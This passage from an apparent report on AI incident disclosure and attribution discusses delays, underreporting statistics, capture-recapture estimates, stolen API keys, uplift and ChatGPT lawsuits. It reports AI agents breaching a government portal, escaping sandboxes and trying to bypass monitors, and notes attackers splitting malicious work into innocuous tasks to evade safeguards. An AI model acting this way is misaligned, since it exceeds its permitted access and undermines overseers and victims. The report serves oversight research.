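Anthropic discovered the tip on September 28, according to Landymore's *Police Furious After an Anthropic AI Model Submitted a Bogus Tip* (2026), and told the police on October 7, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026). The police called the delay "unacceptable", but nearly 90% of it passed before Anthropic discovered the tip. A legal deadline of 15 days from discovery, such as California's, would not have shortened the wait.

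Such a deadline would have helped in Australia. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the case from documents tabled in parliament. OpenAI had asked an internal agent to research medical spending, and the agent hacked into a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare. OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by August 12, after a review of billions of runs. It emailed the agency four weeks later, at an address meant for tip-offs from the public, and staff first saw the message almost 36 hours later. The prime minister's office did not hear for nine days. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised for the unauthorised access and for its response. As Fischer and Presta note, it admitted that it should have shared preliminary findings before it finished investigating.

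Google learned of its case from an outside company, Irregular, which ran the tests and said it had notified the developers in late July (Sabin, 2026, *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*). Google confirmed the break-ins publicly only after the Wall Street Journal asked about them. A Google security executive said her team had contacted the affected companies, so those companies may have known before the public did.

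All three incidents eventually became public, but some incidents never do, so these delays probably understate how long a typical incident stays hidden. The delays also make any count for recent months provisional. Epidemiologists correct for this by looking at how quickly earlier cases surfaced. If 40% of cases usually surface within three months, ten known cases from the last three months suggest a total of about 25. For AI, there are still too few dated cases to estimate that percentage.

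### Tens of thousands of episodes under review

In September 2026, developers were examining far more incidents than they had published. Mills (2026) reported for Axios, in *Top AI companies probing tens of thousands of security incidents*, that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of episodes in which models had taken steps that outside evaluators would consider problematic. Unnamed sources told Mills that the steps included escaping sandboxes, hijacking websites and trying to bypass monitors. The episodes occurred both in internal tests and in the real world.

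The total includes failed attempts, and the sources knew of no real-world harm from most of the episodes. Some episodes came from testing similar to red-teaming. Mills gives the example of Opus 5.5, which tried to escape its sandbox in 1.5% of runs in an experiment where it could not solve the task any other way. Outsiders can't subtract such episodes from the total because they don't know how many there were.

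The total also means little without the number of runs it came from. Mills's sources said that companies conduct hundreds of thousands of test runs, or more. If 30,000 episodes came from 600,000 runs, the rate would be 5%. But Anthropic alone searched about 481 million transcripts that summer, and 30,000 episodes among that many would be about one in 16,000, roughly 800 times lower. The two rates are not strictly comparable, because a transcript is not always a complete run.

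Comparing the few dozen published cases with the tens of thousands under review doesn't show that developers disclosed well under 1% of incidents, because the cases vary in severity. A developer could reasonably publish a breach of a government portal but not a failed attempt to leave a sandbox, which is much less serious. The Axios account is better evidence of a backlog than of nondisclosure, since a developer that has noticed an incident may take months to work out what happened. Sam Altman said OpenAI's review had "not been as fast as we would have liked", and the company paused training of its most capable models until it had better safeguards.

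### What medicine has measured

Medical researchers have measured how many drug side effects go unreported. Hazell and Shakir's *Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions* (2006) reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries. The studies generally compared the number of reactions reported with the number found by a more intensive search, such as a check of patients' records. In the median study, 94% of reactions had gone unreported. The middle half of the studies ranged from 82% to 98%. Even for specific serious reactions to particular drugs, the median was 85%.

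Small differences between such percentages greatly change the estimated number of reactions. If 82% of reactions go unreported, each report represents between five and six reactions. At 94% it represents about 17, and at 98% it represents 50.

Nothing supports applying the medical studies' median to AI incidents, which would turn the AI Incident Database's 362 incidents from 2025 into a total of about 6,000. AI incidents could be even harder to catch than drug reactions. A patient who falls ill often sees a doctor, who knows which drugs the patient takes and how to report a reaction, while someone who runs a website has no such expert to ask about a strange form submission. But developers often have transcripts, so they could find a much larger share of incidents than doctors report, if they looked. The medical studies also compared reports with a fuller count, which nobody has for AI incidents.

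Research on American hospitals helps to explain why incidents go unreported. *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* (2012), a report by inspectors from the US health department, compared hospitals' own incident reports with harms that doctors had found by reading the records of a sample of Medicare patients. The hospitals' systems had captured about 14% of those harms. Roughly 60% of all the harms were of kinds that staff did not think they had to report. Google's decision about Gemini resembles this more than a cover-up, because the company knew what had happened and put it in a category that it did not disclose.

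An auditor could use the inspectors' method on an AI developer. Reviewers would closely read a random sample of transcripts and check how many of the problems they found had already set off the company's monitoring. This is difficult mainly because serious problems are rare. If one occurs in every 10,000 sessions, reviewers would need to read about 100,000 transcripts to find ten. They could read fewer by sampling heavily from sessions with a warning sign, such as unexpected internet access, and lightly from the rest, then weighting the results to correct for the difference.

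### Estimating the total from two lists

Capture-recapture, a method ecologists use to count animals, can estimate the number of unreported incidents without a complete count. To estimate the number of fish in a lake, ecologists catch some, mark them and put them back. If a tenth of the next catch has marks, the first catch was probably about a tenth of all the fish.

Two lists of incidents can take the place of the two catches. If the lists contain *n*₁ and *n*₂ incidents, and *m* incidents are on both, the first list has captured a share *m*/*n*₂ of the second. If it has captured the same share of all incidents, the total is

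*N* ≈ *n*₁ × *n*₂ / *m*.

Suppose a developer's searches find 60 incidents and victims independently report 40, of which 12 are on both lists. The developer has found 12 of the victims' 40 incidents, or 30%. If it has found 30% of all incidents, the total is

60 × 40 / 12 = 200.

The two lists together contain 60 + 40 − 12 = 88 different incidents, so about 112 of the estimated 200 are on neither. The estimate is rough because it depends on only 12 shared incidents. A standard allowance for chance puts the total between about 120 and 265.

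The method assumes that an incident on one list is no more likely than any other to be on the second. Databases that rely on news stories break this assumption. Suppose 1,000 incidents occur and journalists cover 200 of them. One database picks up 60% of the covered incidents and another picks up 50%, each independently. They will contain 120 and 100 incidents and share about 60, so the estimate is

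120 × 100 / 60 = 200.

This is the number of incidents that journalists covered. The other 800 had no chance of being on either list, so the calculation misses them. The more two databases rely on the same stories, the more complete both appear.

Matching mistakes usually raise the estimate. If researchers recognised only 45 of the 60 shared incidents, perhaps because the databases described them differently, the estimate would rise from 200 to 267. Such mistakes would be a practical problem with the OECD monitor, which can create several entries for one event. The two errors could partly cancel out, but researchers couldn't rely on that.

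No capture-recapture estimate for AI incidents appears to have been published. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) comes closest. In it, a second, wider search that was far from independent of the first found the four known break-ins again, including one that the first search had missed.

A government could probably produce a better estimate than outside researchers. It could compare developers' confidential reports with incidents its agencies had detected on their networks, and neither list would depend on journalists. With a third list, statisticians could also estimate how strongly some of the lists depend on one another. But adding lists will not reveal incidents that leave no trace anyone checks for.

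### Companies that look harder

A developer that searches carefully for incidents can look worse than its competitors. Suppose developer A has 100 incidents and finds 80% of them, while developer B has 400 and finds only 10%. If both report everything they find, the public will see 80 incidents at A and 40 at B, so B will look twice as safe although it has had four times as many incidents.

This could discourage companies from looking. A company that finds nothing has nothing embarrassing to announce and, under most reporting rules, no deadline to meet. Anthropic's two searches in the summer of 2026 led it to disclose four break-ins, while a competitor that had never searched would have had none to disclose. *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop, 2024) warns that voluntary reporting to governments depends on goodwill,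 and that this may bias which companies provide the most information.

A ranking by number of incident reports can be misleading. In a 2009 study of acute hospitals in England, Hutchinson and colleagues found that hospitals with more reports tended to do better on surveys of reporting culture, and found no clear link between the number of reports and death rates. A high count may therefore reflect staff who feel able to speak up.

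Developers could make their incident counts fairer to compare by publishing how many transcripts they searched and what method they used. They could also plant known incidents among the transcripts to estimate how many incidents they miss. If monitors catch 60 of 100 planted cases and also find 30 real ones, there are probably about 50 real ones in total. That estimate will be too low if the planted cases are easier to spot than real ones, which is likely when the same people design the monitors and the test.

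### How aviation gets people to report mistakes

American aviation dealt with the fear of reporting by separating report collection from punishment. In December 1974, an airliner crashed into a mountain while approaching Dulles Airport, near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. Investigators learned that another airline's crew had misunderstood the same approach instructions six weeks earlier and narrowly avoided crashing. That airline had warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached the crew who crashed.

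The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, started a reporting programme in 1975. But pilots were reluctant to admit mistakes to an agency that could take away their licences, so in 1976 the FAA had NASA run the system. Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and others send reports to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System. Analysts read them, sometimes call the reporter for details, and remove names before adding a report to a public database. When they see an urgent hazard, they alert the people who can fix it.

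The FAA has agreed not to use these reports to punish people, except when they involve accidents or crimes. If it learns about a violation another way, a pilot who filed a report within ten days can usually avoid a penalty, provided the violation was inadvertent and the pilot has no other recent violations. Reporting therefore benefits the pilot, whereas legal protection for AI developers has only been proposed.

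NASA also removes the names of airlines, so nobody can use the public database to rank them by number of reports. This means an airline has less to fear from encouraging its pilots to report, but people can't use the database to tell which airline is more dangerous. NASA also warns users not to treat the number of reports as a measure of how common a problem is, because reporting is voluntary.

A similar system could help AI developers learn from one another, but it would do little to test one developer's risk claims. Keeping reports anonymous would also be harder than in aviation. Hundreds of thousands of pilots fly in the United States, but only a handful of companies train frontier models, and a description of how an agent escaped might identify its developer. An anonymous system might work better for employees who want to describe a failure without revealing their identity to their employer.

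Aviation supplements self-reports with other sources of information. Accidents must go to a separate investigator, and many airlines routinely analyse data that aircraft record during flight, which can reveal an unsafe landing that no pilot reported. The nearest equivalent for AI is automated monitoring of transcripts. It can catch incidents that nobody wants to admit, though the company usually controls both the monitoring and the transcripts.

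### When a low count is suspicious

A regulator that knew how much each developer used its models could treat an unusually low number of reports as a reason to investigate. Suppose other developers find two incidents per million agent runs, and one developer reports none in five million. At the others' rate, it should have found about ten. If incidents are independent, the chance of finding none is *e*⁻¹⁰, about one in 22,000, so chance is a poor explanation.

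The developer's models may be safer, or its monitoring may be worse. If its models misbehave one-fifth as often and it looks equally hard, it should find about two incidents, and the chance of finding none is about 14%. If its models are no safer but its monitoring catches only one-twentieth as many incidents, it should find about 0.5, and the chance of finding none is about 61%. The likelihood ratio is

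0.61 ÷ 0.14 ≈ 4.5

in favour of poor monitoring. A regulator who had considered these two explanations equally likely should now give poor monitoring a probability of about 82%.

The result depends on how much safer the models could plausibly be. If they misbehaved one-twentieth as often, a count of zero would fit safer models and poor monitoring equally well. The count cannot establish which explanation is correct, but it can help the regulator decide what to investigate. The developer could then show how it searches for incidents, and an independent tester could plant some to see how many the developer finds.

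Google's silence in August 2026 could have prompted such a check. Anthropic had disclosed on July 30 that exercises built by Irregular had mistakenly given its models internet access. Sabin describes Google as one of the few AI developers that had not yet disclosed a breach of this kind. A regulator with a list of Irregular's customers could have asked each one whether the same fault had affected its tests. Irregular later confirmed that the fault had affected Google's tests.

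Regulators would need better data to do this routinely. Stein and colleagues suggest that governments ask for total model use and breakdowns by sector and location. They acknowledge that the total is a coarse measure and that the breakdowns could be commercially sensitive. For incidents involving agents, the number of agent runs would be more useful than the number of chatbot users, and the count would have to include runs inside the company.

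Reports from victims could provide a more direct check. If government agencies and companies independently reported 20 incidents involving one developer's models, and the developer had reported only five of those, its reports would be about 25% complete. This is the share *m*/*n*₂ from the capture-recapture formula, and the regulator could calculate it without estimating the total number of incidents. It would probably overstate how complete the developer's reports are, because the incidents victims notice are likely to be the easiest for the developer to find. Victims would also report few incidents, since in most of the 2026 cases they had noticed nothing. Those who did notice an intruder would still have to work out that it was an AI agent and which developer's model it used.

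## When can harm be traced to a particular model?

Identifying the model is only one step in connecting an incident to a developer's risk claim. Investigators usually have to answer four questions before the incident can count for or against the claim:

- Was AI involved?
- Which model was it?
- Did the model make a difference, or would the harm have happened anyway?
- Did a safeguard fail that the developer had vouched for?

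Small doubts about each answer add up. An investigator who is 80% confident of each of four answers, assuming the earlier ones are right, should be only about 41% confident of all four (0.8⁴). Some claims can be tested with fewer answers. For example, the gap in Anthropic's bioweapon classifiers disproved a claim even though nobody had traced any harm to it.

Public databases rarely contain all the information needed to trace harm to a particular model. *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Krawczyk, Szczepkowski et al., 2026) describes a CSET classification under which an event counts as AI harm only if the system's behaviour is directly linked to the harm. The AI Incident Database has fields for this classification, but they are optional, and most reports contain only basic details such as the date and the alleged victim.

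### Evidence outside the developer

It can be easier to recognise an AI agent than to identify the model behind it. On July 16, 2026, Hugging Face announced that an autonomous AI agent had carried out an attack on it from start to finish. The public did not learn which models were responsible until five days later, when OpenAI identified GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model (Arnold and Llerena, 2026, *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*).

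Commands issued faster than a person can type are one clue that an attacker used an AI agent. Malicious software can provide better evidence. *How Durable is Our Visibility into AI Cyberattacks?* gives the example of LAMEHUG, a program that uses language models to write new code during an attack. Investigators can occasionally see the attacker's own systems. Check Point Research, a security company's research team, monitored the servers behind malware called VoidLink and worked out how its developer had used AI.

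Attackers can hide much of this evidence by slowing an agent down or removing telltale code. Many victims also never investigate closely enough to learn whether AI was involved. The essay cites a US Justice Department finding that only 15% of cybercrime is reported to law enforcement.

### The stolen key

A developer can usually tell which model was used from its own logs, which record the request, the account that made it and the model that replied. Account records may add an email address, payment details and a network location. But identifying an account does not always identify the person using it, as one case in Anthropic's September report shows.

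Anthropic investigated criminals it suspected of belonging to ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding money not to publish it. While breaking into companies, they also stole API keys, the secret codes that let a customer's software use an AI model at the customer's expense. During the roughly three weeks they used one of these keys, they broke into a French retail chain, probed an identity service and continued an attack on a non-profit. One of them also worked on an online shop for stolen payment cards that posed as a French police website.

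The logs could be used to establish that Claude had done this work. But the key belonged to a legitimate customer, so anyone who relied on the account records would have blamed the wrong party. Anthropic lists this "cover" among the benefits of stealing a key, along with its resale value and the free computing. In another case, a politically motivated hacker worked for a month entirely on stolen keys, rotating between them so that the requests blended in with the real owners'.

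Stolen keys also make it harder to estimate how common misuse is. If a developer counts malicious accounts, it may miss an attacker using a legitimate company's account. If it counts the company's account as malicious, it may attribute thousands of innocent requests to the attacker.

### Wrong labels, mixed models and no logs

Even a user who has saved a harmful reply may be wrong about which model produced it. Anthropic found that the Chinese developer Moonshot had secretly passed customers' requests to Claude and presented the answers as coming from its own model, Kimi. It passed on almost 300,000 requests in one ten-day period. A customer who complained about a dangerous answer from Kimi could have been complaining about an answer that Claude produced. In another case, a Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking group sold cheap access to a different model under the name Claude.

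Harm is also hard to trace to a particular model when an operation uses several. The platform behind the chikungunya research sent a competitor's model the sensitive requests that Claude would refuse. Claude had written much of the code that made this possible, because the developer described the task as fixing unnecessary refusals. If the research had led to an outbreak, both models would have contributed, even though Anthropic could truthfully have said that Claude refused the dangerous questions and the competitor that it did not build the platform.

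The developer of an open-weight model may have no log of its use. A consultant in Mali used Claude to build a surveillance system designed to cover about 25 million SIM cards, but the finished system ran on local models. Anthropic could see how he designed it and could ban his account, but the ban did not stop the system from working. Anthropic would have no record of anyone the authorities later tracked with it.

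### Identifying agents and keeping records

GovAI recommends making the attribution of agents more reliable and setting rules on preserving data. Both would make the first two questions easier to answer. Victims now often have only an internet address and some odd entries in a server log.

A developer could make harm easier to trace by attaching a signed identifier to everything its agents send. A website owner could pass the identifier to the developer, which would look up the session. The signature would prevent others from forging the identifier, and the public would not need to learn the customer's name. If the false tip in Philadelphia had carried such an identifier, the police could have learned where it came from without waiting for Anthropic to discover the case.

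Such an identifier system would work best for accidents caused by well-known companies' agents. Criminals who run open-weight models would leave the identifier off, so a missing identifier would not show that a person rather than an AI was responsible. Someone using a stolen key would send a genuine identifier that pointed to the wrong customer. An agent that escaped its test environment might also reach the internet by a route that added no identifier.

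An identifier is useful only if the developer still has the record it refers to. To answer the four questions, that record would need to include the exact version of the model, its instructions, the conversation, any actions the model took, which safeguards were running, and what they flagged. Developers would also have to keep it long enough. Anthropic found the Philadelphia tip 72 days after the event, and could not have done so if it had deleted its transcripts after 30 days.

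Storing every conversation would conflict with privacy, and some customers have good reasons to choose services that store none. A compromise would be to store only a digital fingerprint of each reply, a short code calculated from the text. If a victim later supplied a copy of the reply, the developer could recalculate the code and compare it with the stored one to confirm that its model had written those words. This would fail if anyone had changed even a comma, and it would not help investigators look for victims who had not come forward.

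### Did the model make a difference?

Uplift is the difference between the harm a person did with a model and the harm the same person would have done without it. Investigators can observe only what happened with the model, so they have to estimate what would have happened without it.

Anthropic judges uplift by speed, scale and depth. One suspected ShinyHunters affiliate collected more than 2,100 sets of login tokens from over 40 organisations' systems in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all the work. This is evidence of speed and scale. Depth seems to mean how far the model extends what an attacker knows how to do. Working alone, the hacker with the stolen keys built a search engine over tens of millions of stolen records to look up people linked to a political movement. Anthropic argues that only a year earlier, campaigns like these would have needed many skilled people.

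That is a plausible judgement by people who have seen the evidence, but there is no comparison group. Some of the speed may have come from other tools. The group behind the token thefts also used an existing program, TruffleHog, to search 1.8 million Android apps for passwords and keys. Faster work may also cause no additional harm. A group in Yemen used Claude to write guidance software for a rocket, but the test launch appears to have failed, and the group asked Claude why within hours.

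The size of the uplift also depends on what the attacker would have used instead. If a gang could rob 30 companies with Claude, 25 with the best open-weight model and five with no AI, Claude's uplift would be 25 companies compared with no AI, but only five compared with the open-weight model. A critic who cites the larger number and a developer who cites the smaller one can both be right, so a risk claim about uplift should specify the alternative.

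Harm is easier to trace to a model in a controlled trial. Researchers randomly assign people to work with or without the model, so the two groups should be similar on average, and a large enough difference in their results is probably due to the model. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) against OpenAI cites one such trial, in which Bean and colleagues asked members of the public to diagnose medical problems. Two people described nearly the same symptoms of bleeding around the brain. The AI told one to get emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

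Florida presents the trial as evidence that ChatGPT is dangerous, but by the state's own account, people who used AI misdiagnosed the problem about as often as people who did not. The trial is therefore good evidence that using the AI was no better than doing without it, but fairly weak evidence that it left people worse off. A collection of the AI's bad answers could not have shown this, because it would have left out the mistakes people make on their own.

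Trials are also limited, because researchers can't ask volunteers to rob a real company or release a virus, and a student given an afternoon in a laboratory is a poor substitute for a determined criminal. Incidents show what criminals do with a model, but not how much of that they could have done without it.

### What the families allege and how OpenAI answers

Suicides make it especially hard to tell whether a model made a difference. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died in the spring of 2025 after long conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI that August for wrongful death, among other claims, arguing that the product was defective and that the company had failed to warn users. Florida's complaint repeats many of their allegations, including that ChatGPT helped Adam plan his death. When he wrote that he wanted to leave a sign so that someone would find it and try to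 stop him, ChatGPT allegedly urged him not to leave it.

OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused the death. It says the chatbot directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times and that he had described having suicidal thoughts for years before he used it, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025). In its court filing, the company also blamed Adam's "misuse" and "unauthorized use" (quoted in LexisNexis' *OpenAI defends ChatGPT in lawsuit over U.S. teen's death*). The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, replied that Adam had used ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act" (Carrier Management, 2025).

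Much of what each side says could be true at once. ChatGPT could have recommended a helpline 100 times and also said things that made Adam's death more likely. His earlier suicidal thoughts make it more plausible that he would have died anyway, but they also mean that a harmful reply could have done more damage. OpenAI says the family's complaint quoted the conversations selectively. The company gave the court the transcripts under seal, so the public can't check who is right.

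Even a complete transcript might not show whether a chatbot caused a user's death. If 20 of 100,000 very similar users would die in a year without the chatbot and 30 would die with it, the chatbot would be responsible for 10 additional deaths, or a third of the total. But all 30 families would have transcripts, and many might look much the same. On these figures alone, the chance that the chatbot caused any one of the deaths would be about one in three. An unusually direct exchange, such as the one Adam's parents describe, could justify a higher estimate for that case.

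Other cases are somewhat easier to trace because they involve a physical mechanism. *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*, from Law360, covers a suit by parents who say that ChatGPT designed a schedule for their daughter to come off her anti-seizure medication. Stopping such medication can cause seizures, and an investigator could compare the schedule with the doses she took. In Florida's account of another death, ChatGPT told a Texas teenager that he could safely combine the supplement kratom with Xanax, an anti-anxiety drug. A toxicology report could show whether he had taken both. In each case, a court would still have to consider whether the person would have done the same without ChatGPT's advice.

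Tracing violence to a model requires asking what the attacker could have learned elsewhere. A shooting at Florida State University in 2025 killed two people and injured six. Florida alleges that the student responsible had asked ChatGPT when the student union was busiest and, minutes before the attack, how to operate his gun. OpenAI could argue that he could easily have found this without ChatGPT. The conversations may matter more as a missed warning, since few web searches would have revealed so much about his plans.

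### What the states have to prove

Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight more states followed on October 14. They allege that ChatGPT gave dangerous medical advice, encouraged paranoia, and coached people to kill themselves or hurt others, according to Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026). *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) quotes OpenAI as responding that it has "industry-leading age-specific protections" and that "no system can be perfect".

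The eight suits should not count as eight separate findings. The states share lawyers, and their complaints contain long identical passages, as Bernard and Hendrix (2026) point out in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*.

The states' cases bear more directly on OpenAI's risk claims than the families' do. A family suing over a death has to show that ChatGPT helped cause it. The states are suing under consumer-protection laws and argue that OpenAI misled people about how safe ChatGPT was and how well the company had tested it. They can generally make that case without proving what caused any particular death.

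The dates of the alleged events also matter. Fortune notes that everything in the eight suits may have happened before August 2026, when OpenAI introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers with stronger protections. If so, proving every allegation would let the states show only that OpenAI's earlier claims were wrong. Better evidence about the current version comes from Common Sense Media, a group that reviews technology for families, which found in October that some of the new protections don't work as intended.

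### Would a pattern across many users settle it?

By December 1, a court in San Francisco was handling 33 coordinated lawsuits against OpenAI, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). The number depends partly on how many families hear about the litigation and find a lawyer, so it may not show a pattern of harm. Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents some of the plaintiffs, announced three new suits at once in October.

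The number is also tiny compared with the number of suicides that would occur among ChatGPT's users anyway. About nine people in every 100,000 worldwide die by suicide each year. At that rate, about 72,000 of the 800 million people who used ChatGPT weekly in late 2025 would die by suicide each year. ChatGPT could cause thousands more without anyone being able to detect the increase in the total. The lawsuits therefore cannot establish whether ChatGPT raises the suicide rate.

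Comparing heavy users with light users wouldn't show whether a chatbot caused harm either. Florida cites a four-week study by the MIT Media Lab in which people who spent more time with ChatGPT were lonelier and socialised less. The researchers randomly assigned the type of chatbot and conversation, but participants largely chose how long to chat, so loneliness may have led people to use ChatGPT more.

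A better comparison is between similar people who used different versions of the model. OpenAI already gives new versions to randomly chosen users before some releases. Suppose that one million people kept the old version for a week and another million got the new one. OpenAI estimates that about 0.15% of users show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent in a given week, which would be 1,500 people in the first group. If the new version raised that rate by a tenth, the second group would have 1,650. Chance would typically make the counts differ by about 56, so a gap of 150 would be hard to attribute to chance, although nobody could tell which of the 1,650 people the new version had affected.

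This comparison would work for signs of distress but not for deaths. At the worldwide rate, only about two people in each group would die by suicide in the week, too few to compare. The test would also need to measure distress in the same way for both versions, because a more sympathetic chatbot might lead more people to talk about their distress without causing more of it. And a company could not ethically keep giving people a version it had good reason to think was harmful.

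### Did a safeguard fail?

An investigator can sometimes show that a safeguard failed without settling what caused the harm. In Adam Raine's case, whether a safeguard failed depends on what OpenAI had promised. A claim that ChatGPT refers people in distress to support would be consistent with its more than 100 suggestions to get help, but a claim that it never assists with self-harm would be false if it gave even one of the replies his family describes.

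Outsiders can also test a safeguard directly. Florida's complaint describes researchers at the Center for Countering Digital Hate who posed as teenagers. ChatGPT typically gave them a brief warning and then detailed plans for drug use, extreme dieting or self-injury. No real teenager was involved, so the experiment doesn't measure how many teenagers ChatGPT has harmed. But it is strong evidence against a claim that the chatbot would not give such advice.

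Harm can also occur when a safeguard works as its developer intended. Two researchers used Claude to study and redesign toxins, and Anthropic's biology classifier mostly did not interfere. Anthropic says this was by design, because it built the classifier to stop novices from making known weapons, and these were experts working on new compounds. If one of those compounds later killed someone, the death would be evidence that the classifier's stated task was too narrow, even though the classifier had not failed at it.

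Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests from an Iranian developer of surveillance software, but Anthropic's safeguards were less consistent when he split the work into small tasks that looked harmless. If an AI developer quoted only the 90% refusal rate, the figure would be accurate, but it would cover only openly malicious requests, which a careful attacker would avoid.

### One fraud, three investigators

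The case of the studio that used Claude to run thousands of fake dating profiles shows how much the answers depend on who is asking. Anthropic's side comes from its report, but the victim and the newspaper are hypothetical.

| | A victim | A newspaper | Anthropic, with its logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Was AI involved? | Suspects it, but a video call with a real person could be reassuring | Could prove it with test accounts and interviews with staff | Yes |
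| Which model? | Cannot tell | Might learn from a former employee or leaked documents | Claude for the fake profiles, other companies' models for other tasks |
| Did the model make a difference? | Knows how much money they lost | Could compare the studio with older frauds run by people | Knows how many messages Claude wrote, but not what would have happened without it |
| Did a safeguard fail? | Cannot tell | Could give Claude similar instructions and see whether it refuses | Claude stayed in character, even in some cases where its reasoning had identified the harm |

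Claude ran some of the profiles in the app. The studio's real employees ran others, choosing from replies that another developer's model had suggested. The two kinds of profile looked the same, so a victim who correctly guessed that AI had written a message could still blame the wrong company.

Anthropic has the best evidence about its own model, but it still has to estimate the uplift. Claude wrote about 2.36 million messages in two weeks, or nearly 170,000 a day. If a paid worker could write 500 a day, the studio would have needed about 340 people to match that. Dating fraud on that scale was possible before AI, so Claude may have mostly saved the studio wages. If the studio could not have afforded those workers, much of the fraud would not have happened without Claude or a similar model.

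Anthropic's report does not include the victims' losses. A newspaper could collect bank statements, and perhaps some saved messages, from hundreds of victims. If Anthropic then found the same messages in its logs, investigators could work out how much money people had lost after talking to Claude and how much after talking to the studio's employees.

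## What does the absence of a catastrophe prove?

No AI model is known to have caused mass death or comparable damage, so anyone checking a claim about catastrophic risk has mostly the absence of catastrophes as evidence. That absence is some evidence, but it is much weaker than it seems for risks as small as the ones developers call "very low".

### The rule of three

Suppose that every trial carries the same small chance *p* of a catastrophe, and that the trials are independent. The chance that *n* trials all pass quietly is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Statisticians commonly ask how large *p* could be before a quiet run became surprising, and they treat anything with less than a 5% chance as surprising. At the limit,

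(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, which leaves

*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

According to the rule of three, if no event occurs in *n* independent trials, the 95% upper limit on the event rate is about 3/*n*. Any higher rate would have produced at least one event at least 95% of the time. This does not mean that the true rate has a 95% probability of being below the limit.

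For AI, one trial could be a model-year, meaning one frontier model in public use for one year. If about ten such models have been in use at any time in the four years since ChatGPT came out, that makes 40 model-years, and the upper limit is 3/40, or 7.5% per model-year. The table compares this record with several possible risks.

| Yearly chance of a catastrophe per model | Chance of 40 quiet model-years | Quiet model-years needed to exclude it |
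|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.5% | 30 |
| 1% | 67% | 300 |
| 0.1% | 96% | 3,000 |
| 0.01% | 99.6% | 30,000 |

The record is good evidence against a yearly chance of 10%, but it barely distinguishes between the other three. The likelihood ratio between 1% and 0.01% is only about 1.5, even though the risks differ a hundredfold. With ten models in use, it would take 30 quiet years to exclude a yearly chance of 1% per model and 3,000 years to exclude 0.01%. Yet 1% per model is a substantial risk, because across ten models it comes to almost a one in ten chance of a catastrophe every year.

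Measuring risk per session instead of per model-year doesn't make the evidence stronger. If each model handles a billion sessions a year, the record contains 40 billion sessions without a catastrophe, and the upper limit falls to less than one catastrophe in 13 billion sessions. At a billion sessions per model-year, the upper limit is still 7.5% per model-year.

The rule also assumes that somebody would have noticed the event. This is reasonable for mass death, but less so for sabotage that only makes a later catastrophe more likely. A model could already have carried out such sabotage without anyone noticing.

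### A few quiet weeks

In March, METR counted a much shorter record, a few quiet weeks of public use, as some evidence in favour of Claude Opus 4.6. Suppose a dangerous model would have had a 10% chance of causing a visible major incident in that time, and a safe model almost none. The absence of such an incident then multiplies the odds that the model is dangerous by about 0.9, so someone who had put the chance of danger at 10% should lower it only to 9.1%.

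More weeks without an incident might add little evidence that a model is safe. If a dangerous model had an independent 10% chance of causing an incident each week, ten weeks without one would multiply the odds that the model is dangerous by 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35. But the 10% could also mean that one dangerous model in ten is reckless and causes an incident in the first week, while the other nine wait for a better opportunity. In that case, the factor stays at 0.9 for as long as they wait.

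METR also mentioned that nobody had given a dramatic demonstration of new capabilities, which may be the more useful half of its remark. Thousands of people try to get impressive results out of a new model in its first weeks. If Opus 4.6 had been far more capable than Anthropic's tests indicated, somebody might have had a 60% chance of showing it by March. The lack of a demonstration would then multiply the odds of such hidden ability by 0.4, lowering a 10% probability to about 4%. METR had found Anthropic's evidence on the model's upper limits thin, and public use partly filled that gap.

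### How many miles would be enough?

Counting accidents works much better for driverless cars. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock calculated how far such cars would have to drive before anyone could compare their safety with that of human drivers. Americans had 1.09 deaths, 77 reported injuries and 190 reported crashes for every 100 million miles driven in 2013. By the rule of three, a fleet would need to drive about 275 million miles (3 ÷ 0.0000000109) without a death to show that its death rate was no higher than the human one.

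That is the best case, because it assumes no deaths. If a fleet does have fatal crashes, the test has to detect a difference between two rates, which takes far more driving. The second row below gives how far a fleet that is actually 20% safer would have to drive to have an 80% chance of passing a test at 95% confidence.

| What the fleet has to show | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
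|---|---|---|---|
| A rate no higher than the human one, with no events at all | 275 million miles | 3.9 million miles | 1.6 million miles |
| A rate 20% below the human one | 11 billion miles | 161 million miles | 65 million miles |

A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about 500 years to cover 11 billion miles. If the cars were only 5% safer than people, the required distance would rise to 215 billion miles. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not "drive their way to safety" before selling the cars, and would need other methods, such as simulation, along with rules that regulators could revise as evidence came in.

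### What Waymo's record supports

Ten years later, one company, Waymo, has driven enough miles to use the table's injury section. Its driverless taxis, which run in several American cities, had covered 271.3 million miles with no human driver by the end of June 2026. It reports 0.67 injury-causing crashes per million miles, 82% fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. Over all those miles, that is about 180 crashes where human drivers would have had more than 1,000, a difference too large to be due to chance.

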